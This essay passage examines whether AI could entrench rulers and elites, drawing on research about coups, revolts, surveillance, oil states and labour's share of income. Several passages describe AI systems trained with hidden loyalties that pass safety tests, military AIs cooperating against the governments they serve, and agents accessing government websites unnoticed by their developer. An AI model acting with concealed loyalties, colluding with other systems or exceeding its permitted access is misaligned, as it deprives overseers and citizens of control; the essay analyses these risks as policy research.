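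A government could make rebellion too dangerous by using AI to identify organisers early and to control armed machines. This would supply the mechanism missing from Orwell's column, but it differs somewhat from a nuclear threat, which deters by promising damage so great that victory would not be worth it. A police state mainly lowers the rebels' chance of winning and punishes those who try, and it can do both without destroying its own capital city.

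Rivals within the government are a separate danger. L Rudolf L points out that a coup would need fewer people if AI ran the army, but that software could also limit who can give orders more strictly than custom does. The essay leaves open which effect would be larger.

Rulers who felt safe might also become more willing to compromise. *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes* (2026), which studies Israel and South Africa, argues that a state with a mature nuclear deterrent can more easily make concessions over land because it no longer depends on territory for security. If the deterrent is immature, or domestic politics rule out compromise, the state tightens its control of disputed land instead. By analogy, rulers might be most repressive while their AI defences were still unreliable. The analogy is loose, however, because a ruling group that shares power may lose all of it, which is a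 greater risk than losing a province that the state can survive without.

Rules that deny challengers what they seize already exist within states. Courts return stolen property, and the African Union suspends governments that take power in a coup. It suspended Gabon in 2023 and readmitted it in 2025, after the general who had led the coup won a presidential election. He kept the office he had seized, and the suspension only delayed his acceptance by other governments.

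The ban on conquest leaves states no lawful way to take land without the owner's consent. Domestic law is more permissive, since it lets voters remove a government, tax the rich or break up a monopoly. Rulers who wanted to freeze a hierarchy by law would have to ban these changes as well as theft and coups.

People who were already comfortable might not find it worthwhile to challenge a hierarchy. L Rudolf L thinks that strong enough AI could end material poverty even in a society with a fixed ruling caste. L Rudolf L's essay gives the example of American billionaires giving 1% of their wealth to people abroad. The billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, growing about 70,000-fold, before the gift could provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. Far less might be enough to make people unwilling to risk their lives in a revolt.

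People may also give up because they expect to lose. Money does not reliably buy the best talent today. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far outperformed it. L Rudolf L expects money to buy talent reliably once anyone with enough of it can run copies of the best AI workers. A poor but gifted founder would then have little chance against a rich competitor.

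Automation could also make power and territory more tempting to seize. In the formula V = R + eH − G, it moves output from H, which depends on people's cooperation, to R, which does not. The industrial province in the earlier example was worth 2 to a conqueror who could take a tenth of what its people produced. If machines took over three-quarters of that production, the province would be worth 38 + 1 − 10 = 29. A faction that seized a government would gain in the same way, unless someone could disable the machines remotely. The economic explanation for stable borders therefore gives little reason to expect stable hierarchies in an automated economy.

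The closest counterpart to a settled border is a rule of succession. If everybody knows who will inherit the throne, even people who dislike the heir may accept him to avoid a civil war. Officials, lenders and suppliers also make plans around whoever is in charge. But this protects the position more than the person who holds it. For example, a company's employees usually obey a new owner the day after a takeover.

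### How hierarchies differ from borders

Both neighbours can gain from a fixed border, even if one would have preferred a different line. In the earlier example of the two rivers, the less favoured state needed twenty years to recover what it lost in a ten-year dispute. Suppose a ruling class receives 9 a year and everyone else together receives 1, nobody receives anything during a conflict, and a successful revolt would divide the income equally between the two groups. The people at the bottom would lose 10 over ten years of conflict, then gain an extra 4 a year and recover their losses in two and a half years. The wish to avoid those losses would not by itself protect such an unequal hierarchy, though people with good homes and medical care might still refuse to risk them for a larger share.

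In one respect, however, hierarchies are easier to protect than borders. A government can decide to fight for a province, but millions of poor people find it much harder to act together, because each would benefit from a successful revolt without joining it, and joining could be fatal. Rulers may therefore need to deter only the few people willing to organise a revolt.

Kuwait recovered its territory because stronger states fought for it. Ruling groups have sometimes had similar protectors. Saudi troops entered Bahrain in 2011 to support its monarchy, and Russian air strikes helped save Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria from 2015. But when rebels advanced in late 2024, Russia and Iran did little to stop them, and Assad fell in less than two weeks. The rulers of the most powerful state have no stronger outsider to rescue them, so they can stay in power only while their own forces obey.

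Deterrence can also protect the weak from the strong. North Korea is far poorer than the United States but can discourage an American invasion with a few dozen nuclear warheads. Within a society, deterrence would favour those at the top only if the people below had lost their leverage. L Rudolf L expects AI to take away most of that leverage but mentions a possible exception, in which a commander uses cheap drones and new tactics to defeat an established army. L Rudolf L doubts that this would bring change for the better.

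### What changed inside fixed borders

Governments continued to fall after borders became hard to move. Revolutions removed the shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986. South Africa's white minority government built six nuclear bombs, but these did not stop strikes, sanctions and protests. It dismantled the bombs and then lost power in the 1994 election.

Foreign armies also replaced governments without redrawing borders, as the United States did in Afghanistan and Iraq. Fazal counts both occupations as violent state deaths.

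The economic ranking of states changed too. China's share of world output rose from 2.3% in 1980 to 19.6% in 2025, measured at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. The 1980 figure is an older International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *China as the World's "Largest Economy"*, and the 2025 figure is from the IMF (2026). The two come from different editions of the IMF's data and are not exactly comparable, but revisions probably explain at most a small part of the eightfold rise.

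Other large economies moved down as China moved up. The table combines the IMF's 2025 figures with 1992 figures from *The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM).

| Country | Share of world output in 1992 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about 20% | 14.6% |
| Japan | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Germany | 6% | 2.9% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 3.4% |
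| China | 4% | 19.6% |

China's economy grew from half the size of Japan's in 1992 to about six times the size of Japan's by 2025. CSIS's *Unpacking China's GDP* notes that the United States still has the largest economy at market exchange rates, so whether China ranks first depends on the measure.

China rose without conquering a province from any neighbour. It seized several reefs in the South China Sea and regained Hong Kong and Macau by agreement, but the IMF counts those two economies separately. China's rank among states rose greatly while the Communist Party stayed in power at home. Large gaps also remained within the country. In 2024 output per person was about $31,760 in Beijing and $7,358 in Gansu, the poorest province, according to CSIS.

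Secure borders may even have helped some states to rise. Singapore is smaller than many cities but has become much richer than its larger neighbours, which would have been harder if they could have taken it over. Secure property rights could likewise protect a new company from established rivals. But China rose partly by selling the work of hundreds of millions of people, and poor countries could not do the same if machines could do that work more cheaply.

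## Whether rulers would still need people to enforce their power

A ruler who orders a crackdown needs police to make the arrests, soldiers to fire on crowds that won't leave, and clerks to keep paying both. Any of them can refuse, stall or change sides, so rulers have to keep them content and avoid orders that might provoke a mutiny.

The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, describes how quickly Romanians stopped obeying their dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, in December 1989. The government had called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another city, but the crowd of about 100,000 demanded that Ceaușescu step down. He promised higher salaries and then ordered the security forces to clear the streets. As protests spread across the country, the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and soldiers shot him after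 a summary trial.

East Germany's government collapsed in late 1989, although few governments have known more about their citizens. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of some 16 million people. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and troops waiting for them held back. The Stasi could identify opponents, but the government could no longer count on anyone to stop them by force.

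### How dictators lose power

Crowds bring down fewer dictators than Romania's example suggests. Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, a count that excludes natural deaths, elections and regular handovers. He could establish how 303 of them lost power.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
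| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Stepped down under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik counts any forced removal by insiders as a coup, whether or not soldiers took part, so Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 qualifies. The figures probably understate what crowds can do, because insiders sometimes remove a leader to quell protests. In April 2019 Sudan's generals arrested President Omar al-Bashir after months of protest. That would be a coup under Svolik's definition, but scholars of protest count it as a success for the protesters.

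A coup may also change very little, because insiders can keep replacing each other at the top of the same hierarchy. The Communist Party, for example, still ruled the Soviet Union after Khrushchev's fall.

Svolik argues that coups are common because no independent authority can make a dictator keep his promises to his allies. Their only effective protection is the threat to replace him. A dictator who takes power from them several times without being removed may become strong enough to ignore that threat, as Stalin did. Such rulers usually leave office for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Stalin had a stroke, a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule. Svolik expects few dictators to become this strong, because their allies can usually fight back. If AI could do the allies' work, more dictators might succeed.

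### What happens to revolts

The best-known figures on revolts come from the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), they collected data on 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or free a territory. The non-violent campaigns succeeded far more often than the violent ones, which surprised Chenoweth.

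*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had both begun and ended, about 51% of the non-violent ones and 26% of the violent ones succeeded, meaning they achieved their aim within a year of their peak. The gap remained after allowing for the type of regime, its military capacity and its use of repression. Chenoweth attributes the gap mainly to size, because a large and varied movement is more likely to include the friends, relatives and customers of people the government depends on, and so to win some of those people over. Serbian police ignored orders to shoot in 2000, and many white business owners in South Africa publicly opposed apartheid after years of strikes and boycotts.

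Success has since become rarer. Non-violent campaigns succeeded more than 40% of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, and 65% of the time in the 1990s. After 2010 the rate fell below 34%, and for violent campaigns it fell to 8%. Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence. They also use lethal force more often. Peace Science Digest reports that 92% of non-violent campaigns faced some form of it after 2007, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006.

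Chenoweth puts more of the blame on the movements. The average campaign's peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers came to rely on demonstrations instead of strikes and other forms of non-cooperation that put more pressure on a government. If Chenoweth is right, better organisation could reverse much of the decline in success rates. AI almost certainly didn't cause that decline, since it began before most governments had any useful AI.

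The evidence since 2019 is mixed. The governments of Belarus, Myanmar and Iran crushed huge protests between 2020 and 2022. In Bangladesh, Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled in August 2024 after the army became unwilling to fire on crowds defying her curfew.

### Why elites have shared power

Fear of revolt can also change a country even if no revolt happens. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson used it to explain why ruling elites in Europe and Latin America gave the vote to people who would then tax them. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001), they observe that the poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, for instance during a war or a slump. The elite can offer them money at such a moment, but everyone knows it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is a more believable promise, because they can use it to keep claiming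 a share of the wealth when they no longer threaten revolution.

Suppose a successful revolt would bring the poor an extra 2 units a year for ten years, but they would lose 5 in the fighting, leaving a net gain of 15. If they can revolt in only one of the ten years and the elite can pay them only 3 that year, the payment is too small to prevent a revolt. But if the vote would secure them 1.8 a year, or 18 over the decade, they do better by accepting it. The elite has to offer the vote because the threat is temporary. If the poor could revolt in any year, the elite could buy them off annually and keep the vote to itself.

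These sums are for a revolt that is certain to succeed. If its chance of success is p, and the fighting leaves the poor 5 worse off whether they win or lose, their expected gain is 20p − 5. At p = 0.35 the gain is 2, so a single payment of 3 is enough to prevent a revolt and nobody gets the vote. Below p = 0.25 the poor expect to lose by revolting, and the elite don't have to offer anything. With these invented numbers, AI could end the pressure for reform by cutting a revolt's chance of success below one in four, even if revolt remained possible.

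Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, make the related argument that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater danger and concentrate power when the greater danger is a coup by other insiders. To include threats that never materialised in their test, they first estimated each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup, using information such as the leader's health. If they are right, AI that controlled crowds but left generals dangerous would push governments towards dictatorship.

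Countries can also become democratic without their rulers fearing revolt. The American political scientist Daniel Treisman argues that many autocrats lost power through blunders, such as calling an election they expected to win. AI might not prevent such mistakes. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is also more about how people first gain rights than how they keep them. Citizens who already have the vote could use it to restrict police robots or tax their owners, provided they acted while it was still up to officials and soldiers whether to respect an election result.

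### Surveillance and persuasion

The Stasi needed people to listen to calls and read reports, which limited how many citizens it could follow closely. AI can transcribe calls, recognise faces and pick out the few conversations that might interest the police. Finding organisers early this way is cheaper than dispersing a crowd and does not require soldiers to shoot anyone.

The best evidence that AI can help rulers suppress protest comes from China, though it concerns the much weaker AI of the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared more than 9,000 reported incidents of unrest with nearly three million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. To test whether the purchases reduced later protests, they used the weather, which affects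 whether people gather outdoors but does not depend on the police. Weather that usually favours protest produced less of it in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new software, including products for private customers, so spending on control also helped the industry grow.

Beraja and his colleagues could not measure the cameras' effect directly. A city that invests heavily in facial recognition may also have better-organised police, and reports of unrest may be less complete where censorship is stricter. Surveillance did not prevent the protests of November 2022, when people in several Chinese cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions. The police used phone records and cameras to trace many protesters afterwards, but the government abandoned the restrictions within weeks.

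Democracies buy similar tools. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, the Israeli army's targeting system Lavender and the policing platform that China uses in Xinjiang. They found many of the same features that assist repression in both democracies and autocracies, such as police use of data that other agencies had collected for administration, although they had expected large differences. They chose the six systems partly because public documents about them existed, and they did not measure whether any of the systems reduced protest.

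One of their findings is that rules often require a person to check the system's output, but users comply so poorly that the check means little. This matters especially for refusal, because a government may lose the protection of human judgement long before it replaces any staff. This could happen, for example, if officers approve whatever name the screen displays.

Rulers also need less force if they can change what people want. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for each policy and can pay to move public opinion. Large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones. For example, if the cost were the square of the shift in percentage points, an elite that wanted to drop a policy would pay 1,600 to lower public support from 90% to 50%, but only 25 to lower it from 55% to 50%. An elite that expects to change its mind therefore prefers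 a divided public, and cheaper persuasion leads it to create one sooner.

In Kunievsky's model, two rival elites who take turns in power also have a motive to leave public opinion where the other side would find it hard to shift. Competition may therefore hold opinion in place, while a single ruler prefers to keep it easy to shift. Kunievsky offers no evidence that elites behave this way, and assumes that majority support still matters. A ruler with a fully automated police force might not bother to persuade anyone.

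### Forces loyal to one person

Most of these systems still rely on people to make arrests or fire weapons. The danger of revolt would fall much further if machines did that too. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that security forces restrain a government because they can overthrow it or refuse its orders, and that AI weakens both restraints. They think this could happen without anyone planning it, as states automate one function after another to keep up with their rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a deliberate version, in which a dictator builds a completely loyal army and police force of drones and robots.

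The fullest account of how someone might take power this way is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Davidson and colleagues think that if AI surpassed the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. A traditional plotter has to win over commanders, and enough of their subordinates have to go along, so many people have the chance to refuse or warn the government. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle.

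A head of state or military leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The law might forbid it, but a powerful president could press for systems that put presidential commands first, and the government could deploy them hastily for fear of falling behind a rival country. Even without robot soldiers, loyal AI in the civil service would make it easier for a leader to spy on opponents, censor them and bring cases against them.

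AI could also have a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might secretly have its systems trained to serve his or her interests while appearing to serve the customer. If AI did most of the company's research, no other human would have to know, and each generation of systems could pass the loyalty on to the next. Military robots with such a loyalty might pass every safety test and then take part in a coup.

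The remaining danger is that a few officials or executives might have access to far more capable AI than anyone else, and could increase their advantage until resistance was hopeless.

After such a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve nothing, because AI could do the strikers' work. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had made the coup possible, removing the threat from allies that, in Svolik's account, restrains most dictators. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that people who gained power through AI would probably use the same advantage to secure it.

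Davidson and colleagues recommend firm rules on how governments and companies may use AI, audits of AI systems for hidden loyalties, wider sharing of the best systems, and several independent suppliers for anything critical. Having several suppliers would partly restore the need to win many people's cooperation, since a plotter would have to corrupt them all.

The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on timing. One looks feasible if a single group gets decisive AI well before courts, legislatures and rival agencies have anything comparable. If all of them get it at about the same time, the government's defenders will also be stronger. Replacing people in physical enforcement may take longest, because a country would need a great many robots to patrol its cities without them.

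### An estimate of 23%

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November 2026, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century, and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both conditions holding would put the chance at about 11.5%, before adding any chance of the same outcome if either condition failed.

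More than half of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who allies with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company come to only about 8%, mainly because the company's government could notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

The estimate is one person's careful judgement. It combines gut estimates for the whole with a simple model built from more detailed gut estimates, and nonplus gives wide ranges. There are no past cases to check it against. But dividing the problem into routes makes disagreement easier to locate, since a reader who thinks democracies will keep their lead in AI can lower one number and leave the others alone.

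Much of the 23% also covers scenarios of upheaval. If an autocracy overtook the United States, or a president and a company pushed aside Congress, the courts and most of the rich, many people now at the top would lose their positions. Any frozen order would begin afterwards, with different people in charge.

### Why rulers might become less secure

An automated army would be easier to control from the top but also easier to steal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a cyberattack could give the attackers control of the army's weapons, not just disable them. An insider with the right passwords, such as the head of the unit that maintains the software, might also take control without anyone's help.

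Rulers would also have to survive the transition from human to machine enforcers. As machines took over their jobs, officers would gradually lose the power to resist, which would give them a reason to act early. Dictators who try to weaken their generals have often provoked coups for this reason. A cautious ruler might keep human commanders for years to avoid alarming them, but would still depend on them during that time.

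Even a small remaining risk adds up over long periods. A ruling group with a 1% chance of losing control each year has an 82% chance of lasting twenty years but only a 13% chance of lasting two hundred. AI could therefore make dictators much safer within their own lifetimes and still fall far short of lock-in.

AI systems that replace soldiers may not obey the ruler. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every military to become wholly dependent on AI for protection against other militaries' AI. If the systems on both sides had goals of their own, Cotra thinks they might cooperate against the human governments they were supposed to defend. A ruler who no longer depended on soldiers would then depend on something harder to understand. The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as exposed to this as democracies,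 and that sanctions neither motivate nor deter autonomous AI. A dictator could not control software with bribes or threats to its family, as he can a colonel.

AI agents have already accessed websites that nobody meant them to access. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the country's financial regulator in the middle of the year without the company noticing. The incident shows that a leading developer could lose track of what its own systems were doing, though it was far from a mutiny.

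Copies of one AI system also share its faults. Suppose a ruler has ten army units, each with a 10% chance of refusing an order, and loses power if six or more refuse. If the units decide independently, the chance of losing power is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten run the same software and would all refuse because of the same flaw, the chance is 1 in 10. Human units are not independent either, since soldiers who hear of one mutiny may join it, as probably happened in Romania. But a ruler can see discontent spreading among soldiers and raise their pay, whereas a hidden flaw might give no warning. Using several different systems would reduce this danger, but someone could then turn them against each other.

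Cheap drones could also arm the challengers. They come closer to Orwell's muskets than to his battleships, because small groups can buy the parts and assemble them in a workshop. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Assad in 2024 built their own. After the army seized power in Myanmar in 2021, resistance fighters turned commercial drones into bombers and used them to help capture hundreds of army posts. The army then bought large numbers of drones and jammers, and by 2025 it was retaking towns. A government can usually outspend rebels once it recognises the threat, so drones seem more likely to give challengers a temporary opening than a lasting advantage. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, however, a temporary opening can be enough to make an elite share power.

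AI may help unarmed citizens too. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. That would make it harder to mislead voters where elections still decide who governs. Elsewhere, many people already know that their rulers lie but don't protest because they expect the police to obey orders.

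## Whether people without capital would keep economic leverage

A government with a perfectly loyal police force might still treat people well if it needed their work. Workers can strike, change employers or emigrate, and a government that depends on taxes from wages loses money when they do. Besides withholding their work, voting and revolting, people who own little have few ways to put pressure on those above them. AI that replaced their work could therefore weaken them even if nobody seized power.

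### Money without workers

Rudolf Laine's argument starts from the premise that investors can easily buy capital, meaning productive things such as factories, data centres and software, but struggle to buy exceptional work. *The Intelligence Curse* argues that this is because it takes talent to recognise talent, few people have it, and those who do often care more about their field or mission than about a salary. Labour-replacing AI would remove these obstacles, because buyers could copy the best AI workers and set them to any task.

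The same change would close the routes by which people without money have risen. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI instead of human founders. Scientists would struggle to make discoveries before AI did, and people with new political ideas would compete with a flood of them from AI. Politics might stay open longest, because voters probably want a human to represent them and politicians make the rules. Laine imagines a future in which people trace a family's power to an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

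Governments would also have less reason to invest in their people. Laine gives three reasons states have come to treat people better over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, wealth that made help affordable, and competition that rewarded states with free and educated workers. AI would increase wealth and have an uncertain effect on moral ideas, but educating people would no longer make a state stronger.

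In a note added to the original essay, L Rudolf L complained that many readers thought it was mainly about money or inequality between people. The main worry was that people in general would matter less, which could happen even if everyone owned the same amount.

The argument about governments is the least certain of the three. Even if money could buy any kind of work, voters could still decide how to tax it, and wealth and moral ideas might be enough to keep schools and hospitals open. One way to judge how much governments' need for workers matters is to look at governments that already get their money from other sources.

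### What oil states show

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a country living on AI with one living on oil. Schools and roads raise wages, so a government that taxes wages has a reason to build them. A government that sells oil needs only enough people to get the oil to a port. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on resource income instead of taxes on its people a rentier state. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil, because oil can run out and oil states still need people to staff their armies and offices.

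The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In each country, one autocrat ruled for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept most of the money.

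The two governments had the same income but treated their people very differently, so something other than the need for workers must have mattered. Eibl and Hertog think it was the danger of revolt. Oman's Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion and used public services to win people over. If they are right, a government that AI had freed from both the need for workers and the fear of revolt would lack the usual reasons to spend money on its people.

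The wider research on oil and democracy gives Drago and Laine less support. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy observed that a government with oil money could bribe pressure groups and repress dissidents without having to tax anyone. Hundreds of studies followed, and most linked oil to autocracy. But Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the early statistics used poor measures of oil wealth, and that any such effect is almost entirely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. When they correct for some tiny oil principalities being in the data only because they survived, they find no evidence of an effect.

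Smith and Waldner also point out that Latin America's oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, and that Mexico and Indonesia ended long dictatorships around the end of the twentieth century. Oil may even have helped some new democracies last. The shah of Iran had plenty of oil money in 1979, but no social class was tied closely enough to his rule to defend it.

A country that is already a democracy when AI revenue begins to fund its government might keep sharing the money with its citizens. International IDEA's *Tackling the Resource Curse* notes that, according to a number of studies, democracies manage resource wealth more prudently than other governments, and that scholars often credit the courts and civil services of countries such as Norway for this. Norway had these institutions before it found oil in 1969.

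Even so, no oil state shows what happens when people's work is worth almost nothing. Norway's government gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, but most Norwegian adults have jobs. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates come closer in one respect, because foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of their populations and do most of the work in private companies. Yet citizens receive generous benefits, while the foreigners have few rights and no vote. In these countries, citizenship has brought people more than useful work has. That weakens the claim that governments look after only those whose work they need, but it would not reassure people who lack citizenship.

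### Losing influence without a plot

Laine writes mostly about powerful people and governments whose incentives have changed. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose influence without anyone intending it. Companies serve people partly because they need workers and customers, and governments partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers. Even cultures depend on people to pass on their ideas. If AI takes over these roles, the same institutions can continue with less regard for what people want.

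Competition drives the process, because a company that keeps expensive staff out of loyalty loses business to one that doesn't. The effects also reinforce each other. Companies that no longer employ many people have more reason to lobby for laws that favor automation, and a government that depends on taxes from those companies has more reason to agree.

People would lose influence as customers too. Suppose households do 70% of spending today, and companies and governments do the rest. If the household share fell to 10%, most companies would sell to other companies and governments, and a boycott by households would hardly hurt them. People could still be better off than now if the economy had grown more than sevenfold.

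Unlike the idea of a permanent underclass, this argument does not assume that the rich stay in control. Owners who leave their decisions to AI because it decides better may still own their fortunes but no longer direct them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a plausible process, but they cannot say how fast it would happen or when voters would notice and resist.

### What wages do to a wealth gap

Wages can greatly narrow the wealth gap between someone who starts with little and someone who starts with a lot. Suppose A owns 100 and B owns 1. Both earn a 5% annual return and reinvest it all, and B also saves 2 a year from wages. After 30 years A has 100 × 1.05³⁰, or about 432. B's original 1 has grown to 4.3 and the savings from wages to about 133, for a total of about 137. The ratio has fallen from 100:1 to about 3:1. Without wages, B would have only the 4.3, and the ratio would still be 100:1.

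If B's wages stop after ten years, the ratio stays at about 6:1 from then on. People's later positions would then depend on what they had saved before the machines took over. Wages also do less to narrow the gap when capital earns more. At a return of 20% a year, A's fortune would grow so fast that B would still be behind by 9:1 after 30 years of saving.

The result without wages depends on both people earning the same return, paying no tax, spending nothing and leaving their wealth undivided. The table shows what happens when one of these assumptions changes and B has no wages.

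| Change | Ratio of A's wealth to B's after 30 years |
|---|---|
| None | 100:1 |
| A earns 7% a year, B still earns 5% | 176:1 |
| Both spend 0.05 a year | 429:1 |
| The state taxes A's wealth at 3% a year and spends the money on other things | 40:1 |
| The state shares the same tax equally among 100 people like B | 25:1 |
| A divides the fortune among four heirs, B has one | 25:1 for each heir |

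The assumption about spending is least realistic for B, who has to pay for food and rent. Spending 0.05 a year uses up B's whole return but almost none of A's. A freeze at 100:1 is therefore an optimistic result for a poor person without wages, unless someone else covers those expenses.

The rich would probably also earn higher returns than the poor. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), point out that about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes, which would do little to help produce AI or robots. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors usually cannot buy into these companies. Trammell and Patel accept that AI might make it easier to pool small savings, but they don't expect the poor ever to earn higher returns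 than the rich.

Heirs have broken up many fortunes. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander notes that if each generation had four children, each grandchild would inherit a sixteenth of the original fortune. But some rich families would have few children, so their fortunes would stay large. Trammell and Patel add that an heir who wasted a fortune could no longer earn it back by working, which would give rich parents more reason to lock their money in trusts.

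B saves the same amount whether the 2 a year comes from wages or from a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. But wages give B much more leverage, because an employer who stops paying them loses B's work. A government can stop paying a basic income without losing anything B produces.

### Whether income from work would disappear

In the past, saving by the rich has tended to raise other people's wages. A carpenter can use only one hammer at a time, so as hammers pile up, their owners earn less on each one and compete for carpenters. For this reason, Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong to say that wealth had always tended to concentrate until wars or other shocks broke it up. They think he will be right once robots can do the carpenters' work, because owners will no longer have to compete for carpenters.

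What matters is how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model of production,

capital income ÷ wages ∝ (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital receives 40% of income and workers 60%, and capital per worker then rises tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 6%, because there are too few workers to use all the capital. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to 68%. Most historical estimates of σ are below 1, but AI could raise it far higher.

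In the second case, total wages still rise by 86% because the economy grows about three and a half times, even though workers' share of income almost halves. But wages fall if machines can do the same work for less than a person costs. If an AI system can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents, nobody has to pay that person more than that. Some people would still find work, since even very good machines might be used for more valuable work, but Drago and Laine warn that the pay might not be enough to live on. They think customers' preference for human teachers would help little if nobody had a reason to fund the schools.

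Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a very high level after full automation if everyone pays the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. They suggest a Gini coefficient of 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means one person receives everything. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved more and earned higher returns, inequality would keep growing.

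The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that labour's share falls to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing for ever without its return falling too low to attract savers. If AI hardware, which quickly becomes outdated, loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return after that loss, each new machine must earn 33% a year for investment to keep growing, no matter how many machines already exist. Otherwise, capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%.

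Albrecht gives a good reason not to assume that workers' share of income is likely to fall to zero next. But workers would have lost much of their leverage long before their share reached zero. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that Albrecht uses a model in which people's work is still useful to answer a question about full automation. They disagree mainly about whether people will always be better value than machines at something important, and we can't tell that from past data on hammers and carpenters.

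### The evidence so far

Pay and benefits made up about 58% of US gross domestic income in 1970 and make up roughly half today. The decline fits the predictions, but it began long before today's AI, and more than half of it had happened by 2019, when the share was about 53%.

Economists have blamed the earlier decline on cheaper machinery, foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large companies. AI may explain part of the recent fall, but the figure alone can't show how much. The other half includes the income of the self-employed, some taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so it doesn't all go to the rich.

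Labour's share of income is also a poor measure of leverage, because a group that earns little in total may still be able to stop something important. About 45,000 American dockworkers, a tiny part of the workforce, went on strike in October 2024 and within three days won a pay rise of about 62% over six years, because their strike stopped imports. Such a group loses its leverage only when the work can continue without it.

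Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in an average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies about as much as Saudi Arabia relies on oil, they would have less to lose from a fall in wages. But corporate taxes could also rise because voters had chosen to tax companies more, which could be a sign of voters' power.

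Milanović and Gilman use the word "homoploutia" for being rich in both wages and capital. The share of Americans who are rich in both has risen steadily since the early 1980s, while income inequality has grown and mobility between generations has fallen. Milanović and Gilman point out that managers became capitalists themselves instead of pushing the capitalists aside, as Burnham had expected.

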